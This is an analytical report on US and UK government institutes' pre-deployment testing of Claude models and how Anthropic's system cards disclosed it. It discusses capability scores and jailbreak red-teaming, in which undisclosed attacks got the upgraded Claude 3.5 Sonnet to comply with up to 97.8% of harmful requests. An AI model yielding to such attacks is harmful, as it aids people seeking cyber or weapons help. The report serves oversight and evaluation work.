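# Government Testing of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4: What Was Disclosed and What Was Not

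## Who tests Claude for governments, and on what terms

Anthropic, an American AI company, develops the Claude family of large language models. It released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. With each release it published a system card, which describes a model's tests and safeguards. In both cards, Anthropic reported that a US and a UK government institute had done pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders get access to a model for a limited period before its public release. In November and December 2024, the same institutes had published joint technical reports on their pre-deployment tests of two other models. No joint report on the 2025 Claude models has come to light, so Anthropic's own account is the starting point for learning what the institutes found. How far readers can rely on that account depends partly on who the testers are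 and what they had agreed with Anthropic.

### Two institutes without licensing powers

The UK government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where it was hosting an international summit on the risks of advanced AI. The government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* presents the launch as Britain's contribution to a collaboration on testing that world leaders and AI companies had agreed to there the same day. The institute was renamed the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, and this report uses "UK AISI" for both names. It began inside the science and technology department and now describes itself as part of the Cabinet Office.

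In the founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued that the state should test commercial models because companies were testing their own systems to no common standard and nobody outside could verify the results. It added that tests bearing on national security require very sensitive knowledge that only governments have. The paper also says that the institute is not a regulator, does not set out to designate any system as safe, and is not responsible for a company's decision to release.

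The AI Safety Institute (2024) repeated these limits three months later and added that it gives companies feedback without any warranty of accuracy. It described its role as a secondary check on what developers do. On the institute's first anniversary, its director and chief technology officer, Ilott and Leung, wrote in *Our First Year* that its tests are not "government safety certificates". A developer who reports that UK AISI tested a model is therefore reporting only that the institute examined it, since the institute does not approve models.

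The American counterpart, US AISI, dates from the same month and followed President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Department of Commerce agency responsible for measurement science and technical standards. In 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, a press release of August 2024, describes US AISI's task as developing tests, evaluations and guidelines. That task does not include the power to license a model or block its release.

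### How the institutes get access

The institutes don't license models, so they depend on the companies' consent to test them. In May 2024 the chair of UK AISI noted, in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, that Britain had introduced no new AI legislation. But at Bletchley, eleven countries and several leading companies, including Anthropic, had agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. *Safety first?*, an outside assessment by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, describes the companies' commitment more exactly, as a voluntary one by Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic to give UK AISI access to their latest advanced models before release.

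The promise had some effect. By May 2024 UK AISI had tested one frontier model, which it did not name, before deployment. By November Ilott and Leung reported evaluations of 16 models, some of them already public, and named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with the institute. They also reported a government plan to put UK AISI on a statutory footing, which they thought critical to its power and independence. Anthropic attributes the tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to voluntary memorandums of understanding with both institutes, so those tests had no statutory basis.

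A memorandum of understanding records what the parties intend to do, usually without binding them in law. NIST announced the American memoranda, one with Anthropic and one with OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. Each sets up a framework for US AISI to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also work together on research into evaluating capabilities and risks and reducing those risks. US AISI planned to collaborate closely with UK AISI in giving both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The announcement does not define a major new model, and it does not specify a minimum period of access or which versions of a model the institute would receive.

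The institutes had already agreed to work together under a memorandum their governments signed on 1 April 2024. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* describes it as a plan to develop tests for the most advanced models together. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to build a shared approach to evaluations, including methods and infrastructure, explore staff exchanges, and perform at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. The AI Security Institute's one-line account of the agreement adds that the partners would "share model access", which is not in the government's list.

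The institutes would share information only in accordance with national laws and contracts, so material that Anthropic gives to one does not automatically reach the other, and the company's agreement with either can prevent sharing. The one joint exercise they committed to was on a publicly accessible model, so joint testing before release went beyond that commitment. Their list of intentions does not include joint publication of results, so as far as the published terms show, the joint reports of late 2024 were voluntary.

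### What the public terms leave open

This account relies on descriptions of the agreements rather than their full texts. NIST summarised its memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI in a few sentences and did not attach them to the announcement. The UK government published a note on the "key elements" of the US-UK memorandum instead of the full text. UK AISI has written at some length about how it tests, but its founding paper, statement of approach and anniversary post do not reproduce any agreement with Anthropic.

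The British side has disclosed more about confidentiality than the American side. The AI Safety Institute keeps the details of its methods secret to prevent manipulation of the tests, and it aims to publish only a selection of its results, subject to restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or national-security information. Ilott and Leung gave the same reason for not releasing everything. The word "proprietary" allows the institute to withhold information for commercial reasons as well as because it is dangerous. The institute did not explain in either place whether a company may veto a publication or see a draft beforehand. In its announcement, NIST mentioned feedback to the companies but not publication. It is therefore unclear in both countries whose consent the institutes would need before releasing results on a Claude model.

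In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute described the access that a good test requires. It asked for a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. If a model refuses to discuss a pathogen, testers learn little about what information it could provide, while someone who steals the model or a skilled attacker may get past the refusal. The institute also wanted the version intended for release, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, access for fine-tuning (further training on particular tasks), regular technical discussions with the company's own evaluators, and the results of the company's internal tests for comparison.

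UK AISI protects companies' information by using code names for them and for each pre-deployment exercise, and by restricting information to staff who need it. It also asks companies for protections for its own tests, such as a guarantee that they will not log them. A developer that has the questions could, even by accident, train a later model on them.

The other worry was time. The AI Security Institute estimated that light, automated tests take a few days to run, and one to two weeks in all with quality checks and reporting. A standard round with manual work takes another one to two weeks. The most thorough tests, with full expert probing and sometimes trials with human participants, can take several weeks. To gain time, the institute was considering doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" close to the final model, though it acknowledged that nobody had yet settled how close the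 proxy must be.

These are requests and plans. They show what UK AISI thought a sound test needed and are useful for judging any particular test, but they do not establish what Anthropic granted in 2025.

### How Anthropic set a model's safety level in 2025

Anthropic used its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a set of rules it wrote for itself, to decide which safeguards a new model needed. According to Anthropic's list of versions, version 2.0 was in force when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, and version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, shortly before the release of the Claude 4 models. Anthropic has rewritten the policy since those releases, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) provides for periodic Risk Reports with a procedure for external review.

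That scheme sorted safeguards into tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASL). ASL-2 was the baseline. ASL-3 added stronger defences against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The defences against theft covered criminals, terrorists and most other attackers, but not a state that targets the company specifically. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) tied the move from one tier to the next to capability thresholds. The most relevant threshold here concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. ASL-3 applies once a model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic expected a further threshold, for substantial help to the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state, to require ASL-4.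 It set two more thresholds for models that can automate AI research.

Anthropic set no threshold for cyber attacks that would trigger a change of safety level. It committed to keep assessing the risk and to document notable results alongside its reports. Offensive cyber capability is, however, one of UK AISI's main subjects. In 2025, an alarming cyber result from a government tester could therefore have seriously concerned Anthropic without triggering any predetermined change of level.

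The procedure began with a preliminary check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to be fully assessed. A model met this standard if it had either a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar gains. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could also order a full assessment at their discretion.

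In the full assessment, Anthropic had to map the most likely routes to catastrophic harm and run tests strong enough to show that the model lacked the necessary skills. Its researchers had to make a serious attempt to elicit those skills, including from versions without safety training, and forecast how far results might improve before the next round of testing. If the company could not show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold, it had to act as though the model had reached it. An outside finding could therefore be enough to raise the level of safeguards even if it only cast doubt on the company's case.

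Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes how the Frontier Red Team, which tests for dangerous capabilities, examined six snapshots, or versions of the model saved at different points in its training. One was an early version with minimal fine-tuning, two were helpful-only, two were candidates for release, and the last was the model that Anthropic released. Some did better on CBRN tasks and others on cyber or autonomous work, so the team cautiously used the highest score from any snapshot in its capabilities report, the internal document on which the ASL decision is based. The choice of snapshot also matters when interpreting an outside test, because a result from one version may not hold for another.

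A second group, the Alignment Stress Testing team, then critiqued the report. This normally happens once, but the first results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were hard enough to interpret that the two teams went through several rounds. Anthropic also consulted external experts on the final results. The finished report and the critique went to the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive, who settled on ASL-2 but warned of a "substantial probability" that the next model would need ASL-3. The board of directors also received the report, as did the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to help oversee the company. The critique was independent of the team that ran the tests, but both teams and the two people who made the decision work for Anthropic.

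One way a government institute could influence this process was by supplying evidence during the assessment. Under the policy, Anthropic was to incorporate findings from partner organisations and external evaluations "when available", but it did not commit to waiting for them. It aimed to finish its testing and make its decision within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable. By UK AISI's estimates, a thorough examination could take most of that month.

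The institute could also comment on the capabilities report, and Anthropic sent the report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to both institutes and to METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. Under version 2.2, such comments would ordinarily be used to improve the company's future methods. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would "likely" ask for comments before making a decision only if the issue was high-stakes. Before going ahead with a release, they had to pass any external feedback to the board and the Trust, but neither institute had a vote in the decision.

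Neither route made the findings public. Anthropic promised in versions 2.0 and 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to release "key materials" on the evaluation and deployment of its models, with sensitive information removed. The promise leaves open whether a government tester's findings count as key materials.

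## What a published government test contains

The first of the institutes' two joint reports of late 2024 was about a Claude model. The scores in it don't indicate what current systems can do, but the report is still a useful standard for judging later disclosures because it involved the same developer and the same two institutes, and because the institutes explained how they arrived at their figures.

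### June 2024: a test without published results

The record begins with the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024 and described in an addendum, dated 20 June, to *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024). UK AISI had tested a near-final version before the release and shared its results with US AISI. Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, reported that this was understood to be only the second model submitted to the British institute. UK AISI told him that it would publish some of its results at some point, but no such publication has come to light.

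Without results, commentators had little evidence beyond Anthropic's wording. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post that quotes the company's passage on the test, infers that UK AISI was given only "maximally shallow access". Anthropic had said that its techniques for getting the model to answer without refusing were internal, and the post assumes that it would have mentioned any deeper access for the testers. Google DeepMind, by comparison, had reported that its outside testers could turn safety filters down or off. The inference is weak, since a company can have many reasons for not describing an arrangement.

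The November report did include scores for this model, as a reference model. But those scores came from the version sold to the public, so they do not show what UK AISI had found in June.

### November 2024: how the institutes ran the test

Anthropic released an upgraded model under the same name, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 22 October 2024. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* mentions the two institutes' joint pre-deployment testing in one sentence of its introduction and gives no findings. The institutes published their report on 19 November, 28 days after the release. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), they had never before shared the results of parallel pre-deployment tests.

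The project was joint, but US AISI and UK AISI each ran their own tests. They consulted each other on methods and interpretation and put the results in one document. The tests covered four domains: biology, cyber attacks, software and AI development, and the safeguards that make the model refuse harmful requests. US AISI relied on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that other researchers can also use, while UK AISI combined public tasks with private ones. An outsider could therefore repeat much of the American work on the released model but only part of the British work.

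Many of the tests treated the model as an agent, meaning a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. The testers' software sent the model a description of the task and the available tools. The model replied with reasoning and a proposed command, and the software ran the command in an isolated environment and added the result to the next prompt. This continued until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. The score measures the model and the software together, so a badly built tool can make a capable model look weak.

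Staff at the institutes first tried their agents on a "development set" of tasks used for tuning. They checked the results for faults that were holding the model back, then adjusted the prompts and environments before running the full set. Using separate tasks for tuning prevents testers from fitting an agent to the questions they will score it on. The separation was not perfect. After its full run of cyber tasks, UK AISI corrected a few severe errors, including one in a tool for running Python code, and gave credit by hand where the agent had found the right answer but submitted it in the wrong format. The institutes disclosed these corrections.

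The institutes also tested up to three reference models: the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. People had been using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o for months, so those models' scores helped to show whether the new model added much to what was already available. The institutes had tuned their agents mainly for the two Claude models, which biased the comparison in favor of those models. They accepted this bias to get a cautious estimate of any increase in dangerous capability, but warned that differences between models, especially small ones, could be arbitrary.

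US AISI and UK AISI drew error bars of one standard error around their averages. To calculate the standard error, they measured how widely a model's scores varied from task to task (the standard deviation) and divided that by the square root of the number of tasks. The standard error indicates how much an average might have changed if the testers had chosen other tasks of the same kind.

### Cyber tasks, and what 14 of them can show

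UK AISI tested the model on 47 cyber tasks. Specialists in offensive security had written 32 of them privately, and 15 came from a public competition. All were "capture the flag" challenges, in which the contestant must find a string of characters hidden in a target system. The public tasks came with information on how human competitors had performed. The private ones were less likely to have appeared in a model's training data, and the institute could design them around specific kinds of misuse.

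Expert reviewers rated each task by the skill a person would need to solve it. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer with little or no knowledge of security, while a "cybersecurity apprentice" has one to three years of professional experience. The main measure was Pass@10, the share of tasks a model solves at least once in ten attempts. It suits tasks where users can easily tell whether an attempt has worked and try again if it has not.

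The upgraded Sonnet solved 90% of the 29 non-expert tasks, against 82% for the original Sonnet and 52% for GPT-4o. On the 14 apprentice-level tasks it solved 36%, against 29% for the original Sonnet and none for GPT-4o. All the models failed three tasks at higher levels.

The seven-point gain in the apprentice-level result amounts to one task, since 36% of 14 tasks is five and 29% is four. If each task counts as either solved or failed, the standard deviation for the upgraded model's score of 36% is √(0.36 × 0.64), or about 0.48. Dividing by √14 gives a standard error of about 13 percentage points, almost twice the gap between the models.

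A task-by-task comparison can be more precise than this because both models attempted the same tasks. But if the upgraded model solved the four tasks its predecessor solved and one more, the difference would still be only one standard error from zero. UK AISI treated a larger gap, 36% versus 22% on apprentice-level tasks that involved finding vulnerabilities, as within the margin of error.

This arithmetic requires the number of apprentice-level tasks. US AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the web summary published alongside the report, omits that number. It gives the 36% and the 29%, but breaks down the total of 47 tasks only into public and private ones. Someone who used the total would get a standard error of seven points, about half the true one. The summary warns that smaller differences may fall within the margins of error, but it does not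 identify which ones.

UK AISI staff also investigated some of the failures by hand, giving the model hints or stepping in when it got stuck, to find out how much human help it would need. In one task with three vulnerabilities, the model consistently found two but could not exploit the third, a cryptographic one, even with further hints. In another, it failed to write a working attack after the testers supplied the strategy and a skeleton of the code. These are single cases, but they give some indication, which a success rate does not, of the kind of help a novice could expect from the model.

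The American cyber test used Cybench, a public benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from four professional-level competitions. US AISI gave each model ten attempts at each challenge and up to 100 messages per attempt. The upgraded Sonnet solved 13 challenges in at least one attempt (a Pass@10 of 32.5%), and the best reference model solved 14 (35%). Again, the difference was smaller than the measurement error.

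For Cybench, US AISI published every model's success rate on each challenge, along with the time the first human team took to solve it, which was up to almost 25 hours. No model solved a challenge that had taken the first team more than 75 minutes, which roughly indicates the limit of the models' ability. US AISI also found that halving the message limit to 50 would have lowered the upgraded Sonnet's average success rate by less than one percentage point, so the limit probably did not hold the model back much.

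### Biology and AI development

For biology, US AISI used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions on practical research tasks. Its creators had also tested human experts with PhD-level training. The institute chose five of the eight categories, with 1,166 questions in all. They covered DNA and protein sequences, cloning (copying and combining pieces of DNA), laboratory protocols, and the figures and tables in research papers.

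The experts had been free to use tools for the questions on sequences and cloning, so in its main test US AISI gave the model a Python environment with biology software for those two categories. It then repeated them without the tools for comparison. Without tools, the upgraded Sonnet scored significantly below the experts in every category except tables. With tools, it scored slightly above them on sequences. Its performance on cloning showed no clear change and remained well below theirs. The cloning category had only 33 questions, compared with 600 on sequences.

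In its web summary, US AISI wrote that the model with tools was "at times exceeding" the human baselines. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, a critical commentary by an outside group, cited the biology and safeguard results as evidence of significant shortcomings that raised alarming questions about AI safety. The full report lets readers check how far the biology results support that view. It shows that the model surpassed the experts in one category out of five.

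The institute also recognised that a model can answer multiple-choice questions correctly by eliminating wrong answers. It suggested that trials of people attempting real laboratory work with AI assistance would better measure the practical effect.

US AISI measured skill in AI development with nine tasks from MLAgentBench, a public benchmark in which an agent has to improve the quality or speed of a machine-learning model. A score of 0% matches the starting model or a simple baseline, and 100% normally matches the best human result. The upgraded Sonnet averaged 57%, and the institute's headline figure for the best reference model was 48%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

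The full table also shows a small error in the headline score for the best reference model, the original Sonnet. The headline figure is 48%, but the table lists 46.2%, which matches the average of the nine task scores. The 48% appears to be a mistake or a leftover from an earlier calculation. The difference changes nothing important, but readers can catch it only because US AISI published the scores behind the average.

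UK AISI tested similar skills with its own suite, partly adapted from METR's tasks. The upgraded Sonnet succeeded on 66% of software engineering tasks, against 64% for the best reference model, and on 47% of general reasoning tasks, against 35%. It scored 5% on machine learning, which the suite covered with only two groups of tasks. The institute disclosed that its staff had not run some tasks the intended number of times and may have recorded some technical faults as failures by the model. They believed they had dealt with most of these cases but said the rest might bias the estimates.

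### Safeguards that known attacks could defeat

The safeguard tests produced the clearest findings in the report. The institutes used jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. US AISI combined four of them with harmful requests about cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons or drugs, and other illegal activities, taken from a public dataset called HarmBench. An automated grader rated the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. Without a jailbreak, 98% of answers scored 1, but with any of the four jailbreaks, at least half scored 4 or 5.

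All four attacks were either public or already familiar to UK AISI, and the institutes had not tuned any of them on the upgraded model. UK AISI reported that one attack, which it had developed against the original Sonnet, got the upgraded model to comply with 77.8% of HarmBench requests on the first attempt and 97.8% within five attempts. To check that the attack did not make the model's answers worse, the institute also applied it to difficult but harmless science questions, where accuracy fell only from 60.6% to 60.1%. UK AISI judged that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person. Both institutes noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other companies' models.

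In the addendum, Anthropic reported that the upgraded model correctly refused 89.2% of toxic prompts from a dataset called WildChat. This is compatible with the institutes' figures, because Anthropic tested harmful prompts as they stood, while the institutes were trying to break the model's defences. But a reader who saw only Anthropic's refusal rate could easily have overestimated how well the model would withstand a deliberate attack.

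The institutes tested only the defences built into the model. A company can also try to prevent misuse in other ways, such as by monitoring accounts, so an attacker who jailbreaks the model might still be noticed.

US AISI had access to a non-public, helpful-only version of the upgraded Sonnet, which it used to grade the answers because an ordinary model might refuse to evaluate harmful material. The institutes describe no other use of that version and do not claim to have run the biology or cyber tests on it.

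### What the institutes withheld and disclaimed

UK AISI also tested the upgraded Sonnet's biological capabilities, but stated that it was "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time" and gave no reason. US AISI noted that it had tested only practical research tasks, not knowledge of biological weapons. The report therefore contains little direct evidence on the risk that mattered most for Anthropic's decisions about safety levels.

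The institutes also concealed the details of the jailbreaks, giving them labels such as "Attack 1A", and published only brief descriptions of some of the private cyber tasks. These omissions have an obvious security justification.

Other gaps are harder to attribute to security. The institutes describe their access as "limited" without saying how long it lasted. They shared initial findings with Anthropic before the release but do not say whether the company changed anything as a result. It is also unclear whether the version they tested was identical to the one released. In one place they refer to a pre-deployment version and warn that an updated model might behave differently, but in another they say they tested the publicly available version, whose release they wrongly date to 10 October.

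In a disclaimer near the beginning, US AISI and UK AISI warn readers not to treat the results as an indication of whether the model is safe or appropriate for release. They call their findings preliminary and their assessment partial, limited to a narrow set of domains at one point in time. They say that judging the size and likelihood of a risk would require considering factors outside the evaluation, and that the comparisons with other models are meant to help interpret the results and are not a reliable ranking.

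The institutes had reason to expect that their scores might be too low. They spent much less on each task than a human professional would have cost, and they tried only a few agent designs. Users would have more time to find better ways to improve the model's performance or get round its safeguards. A failure in the test is therefore weaker evidence than a success, because another tester might have made the model succeed.

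### December 2024: OpenAI's o1 and a second look at Claude

On 18 December, 13 days after OpenAI released its o1 model, the institutes published their second report. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) followed much the same plan as in November but covered only three domains, leaving out safeguards. UK AISI again withheld its biology findings. This time US AISI had help with the cyber tests from experts at the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and with biology from experts at the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security, according to its *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

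The institutes found o1 largely comparable to the reference models, which now included the upgraded Sonnet. The exception was Cybench, where o1 solved 45% of the challenges and the best reference model solved 35%. This is better evidence of a real difference than the apprentice-level result in November. The per-task figures show that o1 solved every challenge that any reference model had solved, plus three more, all in cryptography. It solved one of those three in all ten attempts.

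In biology, US AISI followed up on its earlier worry about multiple-choice questions by rewriting five groups of 40 questions on DNA and protein sequences so that the models had to supply the answers themselves. Scores for o1 and most of the reference models generally fell. The November results on sequences came from multiple-choice questions, so they may have overstated what the upgraded Sonnet could do without answer choices. However, some of o1's errors were very small, such as an answer of 380 where the answer key had 379.

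The report was seriously limited because the institutes had received an early version of o1 that had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, and that lacked some of the safety measures planned for the public release. They adapted their agents to compensate but made no claims about other versions of the model. UK AISI's results suggest that these problems could matter a great deal. On tasks that involved faulty software tools, o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts, compared with 73% for o1-preview, OpenAI's earlier model. UK AISI also wrote that it had not had time to establish the upper limit of o1's cyber capabilities.

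The December report contains a second set of scores for the upgraded Sonnet, one month after the first, because it was now a reference model.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet, November | Upgraded Sonnet, December | o1, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI cyber tasks, non-expert level (Pass@10) | 90% | 90% | 79% |
| UK AISI cyber tasks, apprentice level (Pass@10) | 36% of 14 tasks | 46% of 13 tasks | 46% or 36% |
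| Cybench, 40 challenges (Pass@10) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% |
| MLAgentBench (average score) | 57% | 49% | 48% |
| UK AISI software engineering | 66% | 67% | 50% |

Two figures are listed for o1 because the report contradicts itself. US AISI and UK AISI give o1's apprentice-level score as 46% in their summary of the cyber results but 36% in the detailed section, and the web summary repeats the lower figure. If a model either solves or fails each of 13 tasks, it can score 31% (four tasks), 38% (five) or 46% (six), but not 36%. The lower figure may therefore come from a different set of tasks, but it is unclear from the report which figure is right.

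The upgraded Sonnet's results also changed between November and December. Its apprentice-level score rose by ten points, from five tasks out of 14 to six out of 13. Its MLAgentBench score fell by eight or nine points, about as much as its lead over the best reference model in November. The original Sonnet's score fell further, from 46% to 30%, although the model had been on public sale throughout. US AISI had changed the test in the meantime, allowing ten attempts per task instead of five and up to 100 messages instead of 60. The December average also covers eight tasks, although the text refers to nine. The missing task does not explain the upgraded Sonnet's fall, because leaving it out of the November results would have raised the model's average slightly.

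In December, US AISI and UK AISI noted that the error bars do not reflect how much the results might change with a different agent design. The upgraded Sonnet's November lead on MLAgentBench was not statistically significant, and it disappeared in the December comparison, which added o1-preview. Sonnet scored 48.6% and o1-preview scored 48.7%.

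## What the two system cards say

Anthropic describes the institutes' tests of its 2025 models mainly in seven sentences. Three are in the 43-page card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and four are in the 120-plus-page card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both cards place them under the heading "Third party assessments", after a long account of Anthropic's own tests. A few remarks elsewhere add to them, and one, on chemical weapons, suggests that Anthropic relied on the institutes more than the main passages indicate.

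### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In the first card, Anthropic wrote that the institutes had tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet before deployment "across the domains outlined in our RSP framework". Earlier in the card, the company listed these domains as CBRN weapons, cybersecurity and autonomous capabilities.

The phrase is broad and doesn't show how much the institutes examined. Both may have tested the model in all three domains, or they may have divided the work. "CBRN" is also a broad term. Anthropic could have written the same sentence whether the testing was a set of questions on practical biology research, like the one US AISI used in 2024, or a thorough examination by weapons specialists.

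Anthropic added that the testing had contributed to its understanding of capabilities relevant to national security, and that "we drew on this analysis to inform our ASL determination". This is the most direct statement in either card that the institutes' work influenced a decision about safeguards. Some results must therefore have reached the company before it decided on ASL-2.

The sentence leaves open what the institutes found and how much difference their findings made. Anthropic could have written it if the institutes had thought the model well short of the ASL-3 threshold, if they had raised doubts that the company considered and set aside, or if their results had been too limited to change anyone's mind.

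The rest of the card doesn't settle the matter, because Anthropic argued for ASL-2 from other evidence. In two controlled trials, participants had 12 hours over two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others could also use a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without safeguards. The average score was 24% without the model and 50% with it among outside participants, and 27% without and 57% with it among Anthropic employees. In both groups this was an "uplift" of about 2.1 times, and Anthropic treated anything up to 2.8 times as an acceptable level of risk. Experts from Deloitte, a consulting firm, also questioned the model at length and found that it still made errors that would have prevented success in the real world.

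The model's score of 69.7% on a long series of virology tasks was less reassuring. Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out ASL-3 capabilities on this test and a score above 80% as a sign of them. Scores in between called for additional evaluation. The institutes' view of the model's biological skills could have been important evidence here, but Anthropic did not report it.

### Claude Opus 4, but not Claude Sonnet 4

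The passage on government testing in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude 4 is slightly longer than the one in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, but in some ways less informative.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, February 2025 | Claude 4 card, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested by the institutes | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 |
| Basis for the tests | "voluntary Memorandums of Understanding" | Not stated |
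| Domains | "the domains outlined in our RSP framework" | CBRN, cybersecurity and autonomous capabilities |
| Use of the results | Anthropic "drew on this analysis" in its ASL decision | The evaluations "complement our internal safety testing" |
| Capabilities report | Anthropic "provided a copy" to both institutes | The institutes "will also receive a minimally redacted copy" |
| METR | Also received the report | Not mentioned in the passage |

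The domains are the same in both cards, although Anthropic spelled them out in the second. It also described the testing of Opus 4 as "joint", a word it had not used about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The word is weak evidence of how closely the institutes worked together in 2025, because Anthropic probably copied the sentence from one it published in October 2024 about the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two sentences are almost identical. Only the name of the model has changed, along with "UK AI Safety Institute", which became "UK AI Security Institute".

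In the next sentence, Anthropic called the tests "independent assessments". This is consistent with "joint" if each institute ran its own tests, as in 2024. Anthropic may also have meant only that the institutes were independent of the company.

Anthropic's accounts gave METR a smaller role over time. In October 2024, Anthropic reported collaborating with METR on an independent assessment of the upgraded Sonnet. In February 2025, it mentioned METR only as a recipient of the capabilities report. The Claude 4 card omits METR from its third-party passage, but elsewhere includes one of METR's public tasks as a measure of programming skill. Anthropic also lists METR and both institutes on its voluntary commitments page as organisations that have tested its models, but does not specify there which models each one tested.

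The more important omission is Claude Sonnet 4. The card covers both Claude 4 models, but Anthropic named only Opus 4 as a subject of the institutes' tests. The institutes may have tested Sonnet 4 too, but nothing in the passage shows that they did, so saying they tested "Claude 4" before release goes beyond the card.

Anthropic reported government testing only for Opus 4, which it gave the stricter ASL-3 protections as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The lack of reported government testing for Sonnet 4 matters because keeping it at ASL-2 required Anthropic to judge that the model was not dangerous enough to need more. The evidence for this judgement was fairly strong in the weapons-planning trial, where Sonnet 4 raised participants' scores by a factor of 1.70. But it scored 0.55 and 0.635 on two sets of virology tasks, within the range that called for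 additional evaluation.

Even for Opus 4, Anthropic did not say that the institutes' results affected its decision. It wrote that their evaluations "complement our internal safety testing" and provide a more thorough understanding of risks before deployment. Both statements would be true of almost any competent outside test.

A link does appear earlier in the card, where Anthropic describes how it chooses a safety level. It lists the kinds of evidence it gathered: automated evaluations, uplift trials, red-teaming (probing a model as an adversary would) by outside experts, and "third-party assessments". The passage on the institutes is headed "Third party assessments", so Anthropic very likely counted their tests among this evidence. Readers have to infer this connection, whereas Anthropic stated it outright in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card.

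Anthropic wrote that several of its "external red-teaming partners" had found Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. There is not enough evidence in the card to attribute this remark to the government institutes. In its chapter on CBRN tests, Anthropic distinguishes between "external red-teaming" partners and "pre-deployment evaluation partners". The institutes fit better in the second group, and the card elsewhere describes red-teaming by Deloitte.

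Anthropic justified its choice of ASL-3 for Opus 4 mainly with its own results and those of its contractors. In the planning trial, participants who used Opus 4 averaged 63%, compared with 25% for those without a model. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 2.53 times, under its limit of 2.8 but too close for the company to rule out ASL-3. On one of the virology tasks, Opus 4 scored 0.83, above the 80% mark. Deloitte's experts noted substantially increased risk in certain parts of acquiring a biological weapon. In making this argument, Anthropic did not say whether the institutes agreed with it.

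### The institutes' results and Anthropic's report

The two passages mix two separate exchanges of information. The institutes tested the models and told Anthropic something about what they found. Anthropic wrote a capabilities report about its own tests and gave it, or promised to give it, to the institutes. The "minimally redacted copy" in the Claude 4 card is a report by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, though a hurried reader could mistake it for a report by the institutes.

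The system cards are more specific about what Anthropic sent than about what it received. Both name the report Anthropic shared and its recipients. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet card adds that the purpose was to get feedback, and the Claude 4 card mentions redactions. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet card refers to the institutes' findings only as "this analysis" and does not say whether they arrived as a written report, a table of scores or a briefing. The Claude 4 card does not mention Anthropic receiving any findings, although it is hard to see how the tests could have improved its understanding of the risks otherwise.

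The capabilities report would give the institutes much more information about Anthropic's tests than the cards give the public. The cards generally present results from the final version of each model, whereas the capabilities reports also drew on earlier snapshots. Anthropic also left some thresholds and results on CBRN weapons out of the cards because it considered them sensitive. The institutes could therefore check Anthropic's reasoning in a way that outsiders could not. Neither card reports whether they did so or what they thought of it.

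They may not have had the chance to do so before the decision. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic wrote that it had "provided a copy", which means it shared the report before publishing the card, but not necessarily before choosing ASL-2. Anthropic also did not say which version of the report it had shared.

The future tense is clearer for Opus 4. The institutes had not yet received the promised copy when Anthropic published the card, so their comments on that copy could not have influenced the decision the card describes. Anthropic may have discussed earlier drafts or individual results with them, but it did not mention doing so.

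The cards are also somewhat inconsistent about how much the institutes would see. In both, Anthropic said that it shared its "complete assessment" of CBRN risks with its pre-deployment evaluation partners. But in the Claude 4 card, it promised these institutes a "minimally redacted" version of the capabilities report, which would leave some material out.

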